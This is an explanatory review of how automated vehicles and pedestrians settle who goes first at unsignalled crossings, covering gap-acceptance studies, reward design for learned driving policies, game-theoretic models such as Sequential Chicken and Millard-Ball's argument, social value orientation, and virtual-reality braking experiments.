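# How automated vehicles should behave around pedestrians: learned driving policies and human judgement

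## What a vehicle and a pedestrian must settle at a crossing

An automated vehicle is driven by software, with or without a person on board to supervise. On a motorway the software deals almost entirely with other vehicles, but in a town it also has to deal with pedestrians, many of whom cross where there is no traffic light. Either the vehicle or the pedestrian then has to go first, and each needs to tell what the other is about to do.

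Engineers can write rules for how the vehicle should behave at a crossing, or software can learn this behaviour, either by copying recordings of human drivers or by trial and error in simulation. Learning is attractive because much of what people do at the kerb is not written in any rulebook. But unwritten behaviour is hard to learn, because engineers must define good behaviour for the software through recorded examples or a numerical score.

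### One encounter in numbers

A car drives at 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second) along a street with no signal and no marked crossing. Forty metres ahead, a woman at the kerb wants to cross. At its present speed the car will reach her path in 40 / 8.3 = 4.8 seconds, which traffic researchers call the time to arrival. The lane is 3.5 metres wide, and at a walking speed of 1.3 m/s she needs 2.7 seconds to cross it. If she steps off at once, she will be clear of the lane 2.1 seconds before the car gets there. This gap is the post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving the conflict point and the other reaching it.

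The car can also let her go first. Braking at 2.5 m/s², it stops in v²/2a, or about 14 metres. Even braking gently at 1 m/s², it would stop in 35 metres, five metres short of her path.

So either the pedestrian or the car can go first, and physics does not determine which should. But after hesitating for 2.1 seconds, the pedestrian can no longer clear the lane ahead of a car that holds its speed. One second later, the car passes the last point from which it could stop in time by braking at 2.5 m/s².

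### How people usually settle it

Her part is gap acceptance, the decision to cross in front of an approaching vehicle. Pedestrians are generally more likely to cross the longer the vehicle will take to arrive, according to the findings surveyed in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026). The threshold is less certain. In *Wait or cross?*, Ye, Che and colleagues (2026) showed 603 people virtual-reality videos of automated trucks driving in convoy and asked when they would cross. Participants let about five gaps go by on average, and the mean gap they accepted was 5.35 seconds. The study used trucks rather than cars, and participants only said when they would cross, but the figure suggests that people could reasonably differ over a gap of 4.8 seconds.

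People who have been waiting can also judge the same gap differently. *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* (2023) reports an experiment in which 27.9% of pedestrians accepted a 3-second gap when it came fourth in the stream, 10.5% when it came fifth, and 8.1% when it came sixth. Part of the drop may be because bolder people have already crossed by the sixth gap. Either way, time to arrival alone is not enough for a vehicle to predict what a pedestrian will do.

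In *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories*, Terwilliger, Toyoda and colleagues (2019) studied crossing decisions on real streets. Earlier research had examined at length how gap acceptance depends on the time to arrival, but had not systematically explored how changes in a car's motion act as a signal. Using MIT's recordings of everyday driving, they found evidence that a change in the time to arrival can be a powerful signal between driver and pedestrian.

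Time to arrival rises only if the driver brakes quite firmly. It is distance divided by speed, d/v, and for a car at constant speed it falls by one second every second. For a car braking at rate b, it changes at the rate −1 + db/v², so it rises only when b exceeds v²/d, which is twice the braking needed to stop exactly at her path. For the car at 40 metres, this threshold is 1.7 m/s². Braking at 2.5 m/s² makes the time to arrival rise immediately, while braking at 1 m/s² makes it rise only after about five seconds, when the car is some 11 metres away, although that car is going to stop too.

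This cue is therefore slow to reveal that a car is yielding gently. But *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Crosato, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies in which pedestrians felt comfortable and set off quickly when a car slowed early and braked lightly, and backed away when it braked harshly. It also cites evidence that pedestrians find it hard to understand a car that creeps towards them while yielding.

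Speed also affects which gaps people accept. Ye and colleagues describe an experiment by Tian and colleagues (2022), in which 60 people in a virtual environment faced pairs of automated vehicles at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with gaps of 2 to 5 seconds. People tended to accept shorter gaps when the vehicles were faster. Crosato and colleagues interpret the wider literature as showing that people judge distance more readily than time, which could explain this result. A car 4.8 seconds away is 53 metres off at 40 km/h and 40 metres off at 30 km/h, so the faster car looks safer, although it needs 25 metres to stop instead of 14.

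Studies disagree on this point. Ye and colleagues also list several studies, many of them street observations, in which people accepted gaps less often as vehicles approached faster. The two sets of findings may be compatible, because experimenters can hold the time gap fixed while varying speed, but on a street almost all conditions vary.

Drivers also help determine the gap. *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* (2020) distinguishes the gap when a pedestrian steps out (4.8 seconds for the woman at the kerb) from the smallest gap during the crossing, which usually comes just as the pedestrian leaves the car's path (2.1 seconds). Drivers in its data tried to keep the smallest gap above a certain value, and adjusted their speed when a pedestrian started crossing too late to leave that much time.

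Drivers and pedestrians settle most crossings without a wave or a flash of the lights. In *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) stationed observers at six sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich and recorded 701 encounters. Fewer than 1% of vehicles sounded the horn or flashed their lights, and about 4% of drivers made a hand gesture. At the one zebra crossing, where pedestrians had priority, 73% of vehicles slowed for the pedestrian and 55% stopped. At the five sites where drivers had priority, 0% to 30% slowed, depending on the site, and at most 21% stopped. The study provides little evidence about glances, because the observers could not establish eye contact with certainty and dropped it from their checklist. The roads also had speed limits of about 50 km/h, and people may gesture more at lower speeds.

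There is some evidence that drivers and pedestrians gesture more when priority is unclear. In *Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area*, Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues (2025) found that, when drivers yielded, gestures were more common in ambiguous situations than in regulated ones. Drivers used them to sort out the right of way, while pedestrians mostly used them to say thank you. In *Quantifying the Role of Kinematic and Behavioral Features in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction*, Noonan, Gershon and colleagues (2025) used recorded encounters to infer which features best explained people's choices. At marked crossings, these included pauses, changes in acceleration and time gaps. Elsewhere, distance and mutual gaze mattered.

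Pedestrians can also use a car's position to judge whether it is yielding. Lee and Domeyer, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, report a simulator study in which drivers moved sideways towards pedestrians when yielding and away from them when not. Pedestrians are also more likely to read a stop as yielding when the car stops farther back. People at the kerb pick up these cues without instruction, but a driving program has to be designed or trained to use them.

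### The same encounter as a learning problem

Driving software handles the encounter as a series of small choices, perhaps ten a second. Each choice starts from a state, which is the software's description of the situation. For example, the car is 40 metres away and moving at 8.3 m/s, and a person is standing at the kerb, facing the road. The software then picks an action, such as braking at 1 m/s² or holding speed. The driving policy is the function that maps what the vehicle perceives to what it does next. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard formal definition: a policy assigns a probability to each action in every state.

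In imitation learning, engineers train the policy to copy recorded human driving, so nobody has to define good behaviour. But the policy learns to do whatever the recorded drivers did. At the Leeds site 76% of vehicles passed the pedestrian, and even at the Munich zebra crossing about a quarter did not slow. Lee and Domeyer point out that what people normally do on the road often differs from what would be best.

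Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function R gives a number for each step, based on the state, the action and the state that follows. The numbers for a whole drive add up to its return:

G = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Developers train a driving policy to maximize its expected return. They do this largely in simulation because errors during training could harm real pedestrians, but real people may respond to the vehicle differently from simulated ones (the social simulation-to-real gap).

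The behaviour a vehicle learns depends on the reward function, R. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives a fairly typical example, which encourages the vehicle to arrive quickly without colliding. It rewards forward progress with a weight of 1.5, speed with 0.5 and arrival with 10, and subtracts 5 for a collision.

An even simpler reward shows what this leaves out at the kerb. Suppose the car loses one point for each second of delay, gains one for each second saved, and loses a very large number of points for a collision. It brakes and pulls away at 2.5 m/s² when it yields, and speeds up at 1.5 m/s² when it does not.

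| What happens | Score |
| --- | --- |
| The car speeds up to 40 km/h and she stays on the kerb | +1 |
| The car holds its speed and she waits | 0 |
| The car holds its speed; she crosses at once, with 2.1 s to spare | 0 |
| The car holds its speed; she hesitates, then crosses with 0.2 s to spare | 0 |
| The car stops, she crosses, the car pulls away | −6 |

This reward function gives the vehicle its highest score for scaring the pedestrian off and its lowest for giving way. An easy crossing and a near miss score the same. A learning algorithm that works perfectly will therefore find a policy that keeps people on the kerb wherever it can do so without hitting them. As Knox and colleagues explain, a reward function that omits an outcome treats every version of that outcome as equally good.

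Published rewards have had trouble even with the "never collide" half. Knox and colleagues took nine from the research literature and compared two drives, one that crashes halfway to its destination and one in which the car stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. They then calculated how often a car could crash before each reward would favour leaving it parked. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where this hardly matters.)

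A better fix is to penalize close calls as well as collisions. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, recommend a penalty along these lines, which grows as the time to collision shrinks. This would distinguish the third row of the table from the fourth. Increasing only the collision penalty can make the vehicle too cautious. If that penalty is large enough, the best policy is to stand still whenever anyone is near, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

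But someone still has to choose the number of seconds below which the penalty starts. With the car 4.8 seconds away, the woman has 2.1 seconds to spare. A man with a walking stick who walks at 0.8 m/s needs 4.4 seconds to cross the same lane, so he has 0.4 seconds to spare. None of the rewards that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed changed with the driving context. Many left out comfort, and those that included it essentially covered only the passengers' comfort, through smooth steering and gentle acceleration.

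### Five standards that come apart

"The car should behave well" can mean at least five things, and a vehicle can manage any one of them while failing another.

At a minimum, a vehicle must be collision-free. The car in the fourth row of the table meets this requirement, but it passes less than two metres behind the woman and fails on comfort, at least for her.

A car can obey the traffic code and still be unpredictable to pedestrians. Suppose the local code gives the driver priority, and the car slows to 15 km/h because its software has detected someone near the kerb, then speeds up again because she has not moved. The car has broken no rule, but people read slowing as yielding, so she may have started to walk by then.

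A vehicle is predictable if others can tell in time what it will do. One that never gives way at zebra crossings is very predictable, but it is breaking the law.

Comfortable driving avoids jolting or alarming people in and around the vehicle. An engineer might cap braking at 1 m/s² to keep the ride smooth. If a child then steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h, the car will still be moving at nearly 20 km/h when it reaches the child, even if it brakes without delay. Braking at 2.5 m/s² would stop it in 14 metres.

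Behaviour is acceptable when the people affected judge it fitting. For example, a car might cross a solid centre line to give plenty of room to an old man walking along a road without a pavement. Most onlookers would probably approve, even where the code allows no exception and the manoeuvre is illegal. Abouelazm and colleagues found no mechanism for relaxing a rule in this way in the reward functions they reviewed.

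Acceptability is the hardest of the five to turn into a reward. Sensors can register contact, speed and jerk, but only people can report whether they find a manoeuvre fitting, and they will not all agree. If the car stops for the woman, she gains a few seconds that its passengers lose, and the driver behind may not expect the stop. Crosato and colleagues warn that cautious but unnecessary stops can cause rear-end crashes. All of these people are stakeholders, meaning anyone affected by how the vehicle drives, as are local residents and the authorities. In 2021 Knox and colleagues reported finding no research on measuring how well a reward matches the interests of such a group.

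## Theoretical models of who gives way

To study who gives way, researchers often use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They usually pick the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. The one who swerves loses, but if neither swerves, both crash. A pedestrian and a car at an unmarked crossing are in a similar position, because each would rather go first than wait, but would rather wait than collide.

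### Chicken at the kerb

Suppose each side loses 1 unit if it waits, nothing if it goes first, and C units if they collide, where C is much larger than 1.

| | Car waits | Car goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian waits | Both lose 1 | Pedestrian loses 1, car loses 0 |
| Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian loses 0, car loses 1 | Both lose C |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. This game has three. In two of them, one side goes and the other waits. In the third, the mixed equilibrium, both sides choose at random. If the car goes with probability p, the pedestrian's expected loss is pC if she steps out and 1 if she waits. These are equal when p = 1/C, and the same calculation applies to the car. If C is 100, each side goes 1% of the time, and they collide in one encounter in 10,000.

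When both sides choose at random, they both wait in 98% of encounters and each loses 1 unit on average, which is no better than always waiting. The other two equilibria avoid this waste, but they are dangerous if either side is wrong about which one applies. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the example of a father and daughter about to cross in front of an automated car. The car does best if it keeps its speed and they wait. But if they cross, the payoffs are −50 for the car and −100 for the family, so even a small chance of this makes keeping speed a bad choice.

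If the pedestrian knows that the car always yields, her best reply is always to go, because she loses nothing by going and 1 by waiting. The car then loses time at every encounter. The car travelling at 30 km/h lost six seconds when it stopped for the woman at the kerb. Twenty such stops would add two minutes to a trip, and on a street with a steady stream of pedestrians the car might hardly move.

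An overcautious robot can freeze even among people who have no wish to exploit it. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, credit the name "freezing robot problem" to a 2010 paper by Trautman and Krause. Game theory gives a reason why the problem could get worse over time, because people who see that the machine always stops have an incentive to step out in front of it.

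### Millard-Ball's argument

The planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball extended this reasoning to whole cities in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), which used game theory to analyse how pedestrians would deal with automated cars. According to UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, the pedestrian in his model yielded to a human driver but took priority over an automated car.

He assumes that pedestrians trade time against risk. In the table's terms, a pedestrian steps out if qC is less than 1, where q is her estimate of the chance that the car will not yield. Local habits affect q. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* explains that crossing is riskier where pedestrians normally wait, which gives them more reason to wait.

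The next premise is that fear of human drivers keeps people on the kerb today. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, writes that on most streets pedestrians "invariably yield to cars even when they have the right of way", because they have more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted. This is too strong as a general claim, since most vehicles slowed at the zebra crossing that Lee and colleagues observed. It better fits their other sites, where drivers had priority.

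Millard-Ball assumes that automated cars will avoid risk and obey the law, but developers and regulators could choose otherwise. He also assumes that pedestrians will know how the cars behave, or will find out by dealing with them, as The Register (2016) puts it in its account of the paper. Finally, the car must have room to brake, because no software can stop a car travelling at 30 km/h in time for someone who steps out three metres ahead.

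If all this holds, q falls to almost nothing and pedestrians can cross whenever they like. They even gain from behaving unpredictably, because a step into the road is enough to slow a cautious car. Millard-Ball describes three possible outcomes for cities. Pedestrians may take over the city centre, with cars dropping people off at its edge. Authorities may put up fences and fine people for jaywalking. Or people may keep driving themselves, because a human driver gets through faster.

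One objection is that pedestrians may not trust the car. The condition qC < 1 is hard to meet when C is realistic. Suppose that waiting delays a pedestrian by 5 seconds and that she would give up 5 million seconds, about two months, to avoid being hit. She should then step out only if the chance of the car failing to stop is below one in a million. Few people could be that sure of any machine. Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021), in *Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle*, found that in some virtual-reality scenarios, most participants did not expect the car to stop. But they also describe trials of automated minibuses in which, after a few days, people stepped out on purpose about once every three hours, which suggests that a few people quickly learn that the vehicle will stop.

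Pedestrians may also fail to recognise an automated car, a difficulty that Millard-Ball raises himself, according to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*. Suppose that 90% of cars are automated and always stop, that a fifth of human drivers would not stop for someone who stepped out, and that pedestrians cannot tell the cars apart. Then q is 2%. With C at 100, pedestrians should still wait, and will start crossing freely only once more than 95% of cars are automated. Inconsistencies between automated and human-driven cars could also lead to more crashes during the transition, according to simulations reported by researchers in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. A car with nobody at the wheel is easier to recognise, at least in daylight, so the recognition problem is smaller for driverless taxis than for private cars with someone in the driving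 seat.

A third difficulty is that the argument counts only the pedestrian's own delay and risk. A pedestrian who dislikes making other people stop may wait even when she is certain the car would yield. The size of this effect depends on how much she values the passengers' time.

### Approaching step by step

A pedestrian and a car can usually revise their decisions several times before they meet. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) models this with Sequential Chicken, a series of games of chicken. The pedestrian and the car approach the same point, each along a line of squares. On each turn, both choose simultaneously whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). They cannot steer around each other or stop completely, and they signal only through their positions. The model assigns a small penalty to delay and a much larger one to a collision.

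To solve the game, one starts at the collision point and works backwards. If the car is y squares away and the pedestrian is x squares away, the value of their position is the equilibrium value of a two-by-two game. Its four entries are the values of the positions they could reach next:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car slow | v(y−1, x−1) | v(y−1, x−2) |
| Car fast | v(y−2, x−1) | v(y−2, x−2) |

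A simplified version shows what this produces. Suppose the two sides are level and slowing costs 1. If only one of them slows, the other passes first and the contest is over. If both slow or neither does, they are still level and one decision closer to a collision that costs 100. Let L be the average cost of still being level after this decision, and s the chance that the other side slows. Slowing costs 1 + sL on average and keeping going costs (1 − s)L. The two are equal when

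s = 1/2 − 1/(2L)

At the last decision L is 100, so each side slows with a probability of 49.5%. Each side therefore loses 50.5 on average if they reach that decision, and this becomes L for the previous decision. Repeating the calculation gives the following probabilities.

| Decisions left | Chance that each side slows |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 8% |
| 8 | 22% |
| 6 | 38% |
| 4 | 46% |
| 1 | 49.5% |

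The pedestrian and the car nearly always keep going at first, and become more likely to slow as they get closer. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, describe the same pattern in the full model, where the chance of yielding at each turn rises towards one half. Most encounters end well before the last square, but in the simplified game, a pair that starts with ten decisions left still collides about once in 240 encounters. Fox and colleagues showed that some chance of a collision has to remain if position is the only signal, because a pedestrian who was certain the car would slow would have no reason to slow herself.

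That result rests on a narrow set of assumptions, and Fox and colleagues suggest that other kinds of signal could reduce the risk. A convention could reduce it too. When a game has several equilibria, standard theory does not tell the players which one to choose. *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*, by Camara, Cosar and colleagues, explains how Sequential Chicken makes this choice. The software starts from an equal mixture of all the reasonable equilibria, then lets simulated players adjust to each other until they settle on one. Two perfectly rational players could reach the same answer without communicating, but people at the kerb do not make this calculation. They can rely instead on a rule that both sides know, such as pedestrian priority at a zebra crossing.

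The order of moves also affects who gives way. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) describes a model by Johora and Müller in which one side leads and the other responds. In the game of chicken, a leader who visibly commits to going will win, so the modeller's choice of leader largely determines who gives way.

When the two sides have different amounts to lose, the prediction of who gives way depends on how an equilibrium is chosen. Camara and Fox report that in Sequential Chicken the weaker side yields more often. The mixed equilibrium of the single game gives the opposite result, because each side's chance of going depends on how much the other side would lose in a collision. If the pedestrian would lose 1,000 and the car 100, the pedestrian goes 1% of the time and the car only 0.1%. We therefore cannot tell from the mathematics alone whether pedestrians will give way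 to the stronger party.

### Small penalties in place of crashes

If cars need a threat to make progress, a threat other than a crash would be better. Camara and Fox propose replacing this rare, severe penalty with a frequent, mild one, preferably entering the pedestrian's personal space. They draw on proxemics, the study of how comfortable people feel at different distances from others. The anthropologist Edward Hall divided these distances into an intimate zone (up to 0.45 metres), a personal zone (up to 1.2 metres), a social zone (up to 3.6 metres) and a public zone beyond that.

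In the single game, a smaller penalty has to happen more often to deter the pedestrian. A penalty of 100 makes her indifferent between going and waiting if it happens 1% of the time, while a penalty of 2 has to happen half the time. A penalty below 1 never deters her, because she would rather put up with the discomfort than wait. So a close approach deters people only if they dislike it more than the delay, and someone in a hurry may not. Soni and Fox's test with a very slow vehicle offers some indirect support for the idea. People behaved as if a collision were only as bad as a 3-second delay, which may partly reflect discomfort at being close to the vehicle, though the safety operator on board could also explain the low figure.

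Camara and Fox also use distance to define when a pedestrian has to trust the car. Suppose the car travels at 30 km/h, takes half a second to react and then brakes hard at 7 m/s². It needs about 9 metres to stop, so within that distance, which they call the crash zone, neither the car nor the pedestrian can prevent a crash. A woman walking at 1.3 m/s needs 1.4 seconds to clear the path of a car 1.8 metres wide, and the car covers 11.5 metres in that time. Beyond 11.5 metres, in the escape zone, she can get clear even if the car does not brake. Between 9 and 11.5 metres, in the trust zone, she depends on it to brake. For a man walking at 0.8 m/s, the trust zone extends to nearly 19 metres, so it is about four times as long.

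This difference matters ethically because a car that uses closeness as a threat puts the most pressure on people who are slow to get out of the way, and they are not the people who exploit cautious cars. Camara and Fox acknowledge that their model currently gives every pedestrian the same preferences. Tailoring the threat to a pedestrian's age or clothing could breach equality law, and recognising individuals would raise privacy problems.

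Camara and Fox also acknowledge the wider objection that engineers have a duty to make systems safe for the public, with almost no precedent for designing one to harm people deliberately. If a developer programmed a car to cause an occasional collision, a court might treat a resulting death as premeditated. For milder penalties, the closest comparison they offer is the 2014 controversy over a Facebook experiment that showed some users negative news without their consent. They mention other penalties under discussion, including horns and jets of water, which have the same problem.

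The case for automated cars deterring pedestrians from stepping out is that human drivers already do this by seeming willing to keep going, and that a car which never moves is useless. But it does not follow from the model that the car itself should deter them. Authorities could reach the same result with signals or fines, or a city could accept slower cars. In Sequential Chicken, owners of heavier vehicles get through faster because other people yield to them, which creates a perverse incentive to buy heavier vehicles. Camara and Fox suggest taxes to prevent an arms race.

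### Giving weight to the other side's delay

In the games so far, each side cares only about its own costs. Social value orientation drops this assumption. It is an angle, φ, that describes how much weight someone gives to another person's outcome relative to their own. *RACE-SM* (2024) traces the angle to a ring-shaped model by Griesinger and colleagues. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) applies it to a car and a pedestrian with the usual formula:

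utility = cos(φ) × own outcome + sin(φ) × other's outcome

When φ is 0°, only one's own outcome counts. At 45° both people's outcomes count equally, and at 90° only the other person's counts. Dividing the formula by cos(φ) makes it easier to interpret because, as *How conformity can lead to polarised social behaviour* explains, tan(φ) is the value of one point for the other person, measured in one's own points.

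Suppose that yielding delays the car by 3 seconds and going delays the pedestrian by 5. Yielding has a utility of −3 cos(φ) and going has a utility of −5 sin(φ). The car yields when 5 sin(φ) > 3 cos(φ), which means tan(φ) > 3/5, or φ above about 31°.

The same angle can produce different behaviour at the next crossing. If the car has to stop completely and loses 6 seconds, the threshold rises to 50°, so a car that counts both sides equally would not stop. If two pedestrians are waiting and the software adds up their delays, the threshold drops back to 31°. Developers therefore have to decide whose delays to count before they can interpret the angle.

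The formula also helps address the objection that pedestrians dislike forcing a stop. Suppose that stepping out saves a pedestrian 5 seconds and delays a lone passenger by 6. She steps out if her angle is below 40°. With two passengers, who lose 12 seconds in total, she steps out only if it is below 23°. In a sample of 63 adults, *Personal Values Associated with Prosocial Decisions* reports an average angle of about 30°. A person with that angle would step out in front of a car with one passenger but not two, and would have no reason to wait for an empty one.

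These measurements come from tasks in which people divide money with a stranger, and people may be more or less generous when they are in a hurry on a wet pavement. But many people give some weight to others. *Slow touch targeting CT-fibres does not increase prosocial behaviour* gives the usual range for "prosocial" people as 22.45° to 57.15°. In *Future of nature, our future*, 77% of a Polish sample and 83% of a Swedish sample were classed as prosocial.

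### What could justify an angle

*Socially Compliant Control of Autonomous Vehicles with Application to Eco-Driving* (2024) points out that a designer can simply set the car's angle. This is convenient, but it gives the pedestrian no reason to accept the result.

Another option is to copy people. *Human-like Decision-making at Unsignalized Intersection using Social Value Orientation* (2023) does this with recordings of human driving, and the average of 30° from the money task could also be used. In the worked example, though, a car set to 30° would go first, because the threshold is 31°, but it would yield if the pedestrian's wait were a quarter of a second longer. A policy this sensitive needs better estimates of delay than a car is likely to have. There may also be no single human angle to copy, since *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) lets a driver's angle vary over time. Even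 if we could estimate drivers' angles perfectly, drivers may not be considerate enough to copy.

A designer can also choose the angle that gives the best results. *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022), which deals with automated vehicles among human drivers, finds that an angle between the two extremes gives the best social outcome. The best angle depends on how outcomes are judged. If the goal is the smallest total delay for one car and one pedestrian whose behaviour is fixed, the best angle is 45° by definition. If a second of the pedestrian's delay should count for more than a second of a passenger's, because she is standing in the rain or has already waited for six cars to pass, the best angle is higher.

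A single angle also cannot express every view of fairness. *Heart rate variability is associated with social value orientation in males* notes that people can make the same generous choices because they want the largest total or because they dislike inequality. These motives can conflict at a crossing, where someone who wants the smallest total delay would let a full bus go ahead of a pedestrian who has waited a minute, while someone who dislikes inequality might stop the bus to let the pedestrian cross.

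Developers who train policies with this formula in simulation still have to choose an angle, and no theory determines which one. The choice probably affects courtesy more than safety. If an injury counts as a loss of a million seconds for the pedestrian, and the car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring her by going, her expected loss is 100 seconds. A car that would lose 3 seconds by yielding will then yield at any angle above 2°.

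### Predictions to check on the street

If Millard-Ball is right, people will step out into shorter gaps as they gain experience of cars that always yield. The change should be larger for cars that people can recognise as automated. If residents who had lived with such cars for a year crossed no differently from newcomers, that would count against the argument. The larger claim about cities also requires that automated cars lose more time than human drivers on the same streets, and that the difference grow with the number of pedestrians. A few deliberate tests of the cars would not be enough to confirm that claim.

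Sequential Chicken predicts that when a pedestrian and a car are on course to arrive together, each will rarely slow while they are far apart and will become steadily more likely to slow as they approach. If pedestrians mostly decide once, at the kerb, and keep to that decision, a single game describes them better. The sequential model also predicts that pedestrians yield more to a vehicle that has less to lose in a collision, whereas the mixed equilibrium of the single game predicts that they yield less.

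The proposal about personal space would fail if people interrupted cars that stopped close to them as often as cars that stopped well back. It would also fail if people responded by avoiding the street altogether, because the car would then save time by deterring people who had done nothing to delay it.

Social value orientation predicts that people will step out more readily in front of an empty car than the same car with passengers, provided they can see inside and expect it to stop in both cases. If passengers made no difference, concern for other people's time would not explain why pedestrians wait.

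## Experiments and staged trials with pedestrians

Researchers have to vary one thing at a time to find out whether a car's motion changes what pedestrians do. On an ordinary street, a car that brakes early may also be slower or farther away than one that brakes late. Most experimenters therefore use virtual reality, where they can control how each car approaches and participants can't be hit. A few have worked outdoors, hiding the driver of a real car or watching people encounter driverless pods.

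### Early and late braking

*Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions* (Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment at the University of Leeds in a room whose walls and floor serve as screens. Thirty adults stood beside a simulated one-lane road, 4.2 metres wide, while a car with nobody at the wheel approached at 25, 40 or 55 km/h from 3 or 6 seconds away. The car braked from the start, braked late or held its speed. Each person faced all 18 combinations of speed, time and braking twice, and either walked across or let the car pass, giving 1,080 trials.

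People crossed earlier when the car braked early. In a second task, they watched clips of the same approaches, each ending at a different point, and said whether the car was stopping for them or passing. They recognised yielding more accurately when the car braked early. But the early- and late-braking cars both stopped 2.5 metres from the pedestrian, so the late-braking car braked 2.1 to 2.5 times as hard. We therefore cannot tell how much of the difference came from when the car braked and how much from how hard it braked.

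Participants also tended to assume that a slow car was yielding, whether or not it was. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* describes other research that found the same tendency, especially when the vehicle is close to the crossing.

When the car started far enough away in time, speed had opposite effects in the two tasks. People more readily judged that the slow car was yielding, but more readily crossed in front of the fast one. The second result fits earlier evidence that people judge distance more readily than time. They may cross without working out whether the car will stop when the gap is that long.

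Tian and colleagues gauged the visible evidence of braking by how fast the time to arrival changes. A pedestrian can see this without knowing the car's speed or distance, because the time to arrival equals the car's apparent size divided by the rate at which that size grows. For a car at distance d that brakes evenly and will stop s metres short of her, the earlier formula for this rate becomes

−1 + d / (2(d − s))

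If a car will stop exactly at her path, s is zero and the rate stays at −0.5 throughout the approach. A rate above −0.5 means the car is braking hard enough to stop in time. The table gives the rate for two stopping points.

| Distance from pedestrian | Car will stop 2.5 m short | Car will stop 10 m short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 m | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| 20 m | −0.43 | 0 |
| 15 m | −0.40 | +0.50 |
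| 10 m | −0.33 | Has stopped |

The car that stops 2.5 metres short stays close to the −0.5 threshold until it has almost reached her. The other car stops farther back, and its time to arrival no longer falls once it is 20 metres away. This may be partly why people see stopping farther back as a clearer sign of yielding. The earlier stop makes little difference to the passengers, because a car travelling at 30 km/h from 40 metres away has to brake at 1.2 m/s² instead of 0.9, which is still gentle.

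Braking also tips a car's nose downwards. Tian and colleagues cite experiments in which people understood an approaching vehicle sooner when it braked early and lightly but its nose dipped strongly. Gentle braking normally produces only a slight dip, so a manufacturer would have to exaggerate the dip.

### A car that slows for something else

A car may slow for a queue ahead, and a pedestrian who thinks it is yielding could step out in front of it. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, tested this with 30 people in virtual-reality headsets. Each stood at a kerb with a red traffic light 34 metres down the road. A car approached at 48 km/h and began braking 40 metres away. In 80% of trials it braked at 2.4 m/s² and stopped for the pedestrian. In the rest it braked at 1.5 m/s² and drove on to join the queue at the light.

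A car that yields and one that does not look much alike at first. The calculated change in time to arrival starts at −0.46 for the yielding car and −0.66 for the other. In 41% to 47% of trials, people crossed while the car was still more than 39 metres away, without waiting for more evidence of whether it would yield. In many of the other trials where the car yielded, people waited until it had almost stopped.

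Only crossings made while the car was between 6 and 39 metres away show whether people could read its motion. With no special lights on the car, people crossed in this range in 21% of trials when it was yielding and 11% when it was not. Motion alone therefore gave them useful information, but some still stepped out in front of a car that was not going to stop.

Lights on the car did not make it any clearer whether the car was yielding. In some trials a cyan band around the windscreen pulsed slowly, and in others the headlights flashed. The band made no significant difference compared with no display. With flashing headlights, which British drivers commonly use to give way, people crossed in that middle range in 34% of trials when the car was yielding and 17% when it was not. Crossing became more common in both cases, but the ratio stayed at about two to one. Collisions were also more frequent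 with the headlights than with the band. This is partly because both displays came on whenever the car braked, whatever the reason. A light that came on only for yielding would be more informative, if people learned what it meant and the car never got it wrong. Still, *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces*, a review of such displays, describes a field study in which people relied more on distance and surroundings than on the display. On this evidence, displays add little when the car's motion is already clear.

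### Does it matter that the car is automated?

People may also respond differently to a car if they believe a computer is driving it. Ye and colleagues describe a 2021 virtual-reality experiment in Leeds in which 20 people encountered automated cars with attentive or inattentive drivers. The time gap and whether the car yielded had the most influence on decisions to cross. Participants who thought the vehicle was automated were less likely to cross, but trust in automated vehicles was not significantly associated with their decisions.

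In a 2024 online study of 589 people in China, also described by Ye and colleagues, those with more trust were more willing to cross. These results may not conflict, because twenty people are too few to rule out a modest effect of trust. The Chinese participants also watched videos and said what they would do, so their attitudes may have influenced their answers.

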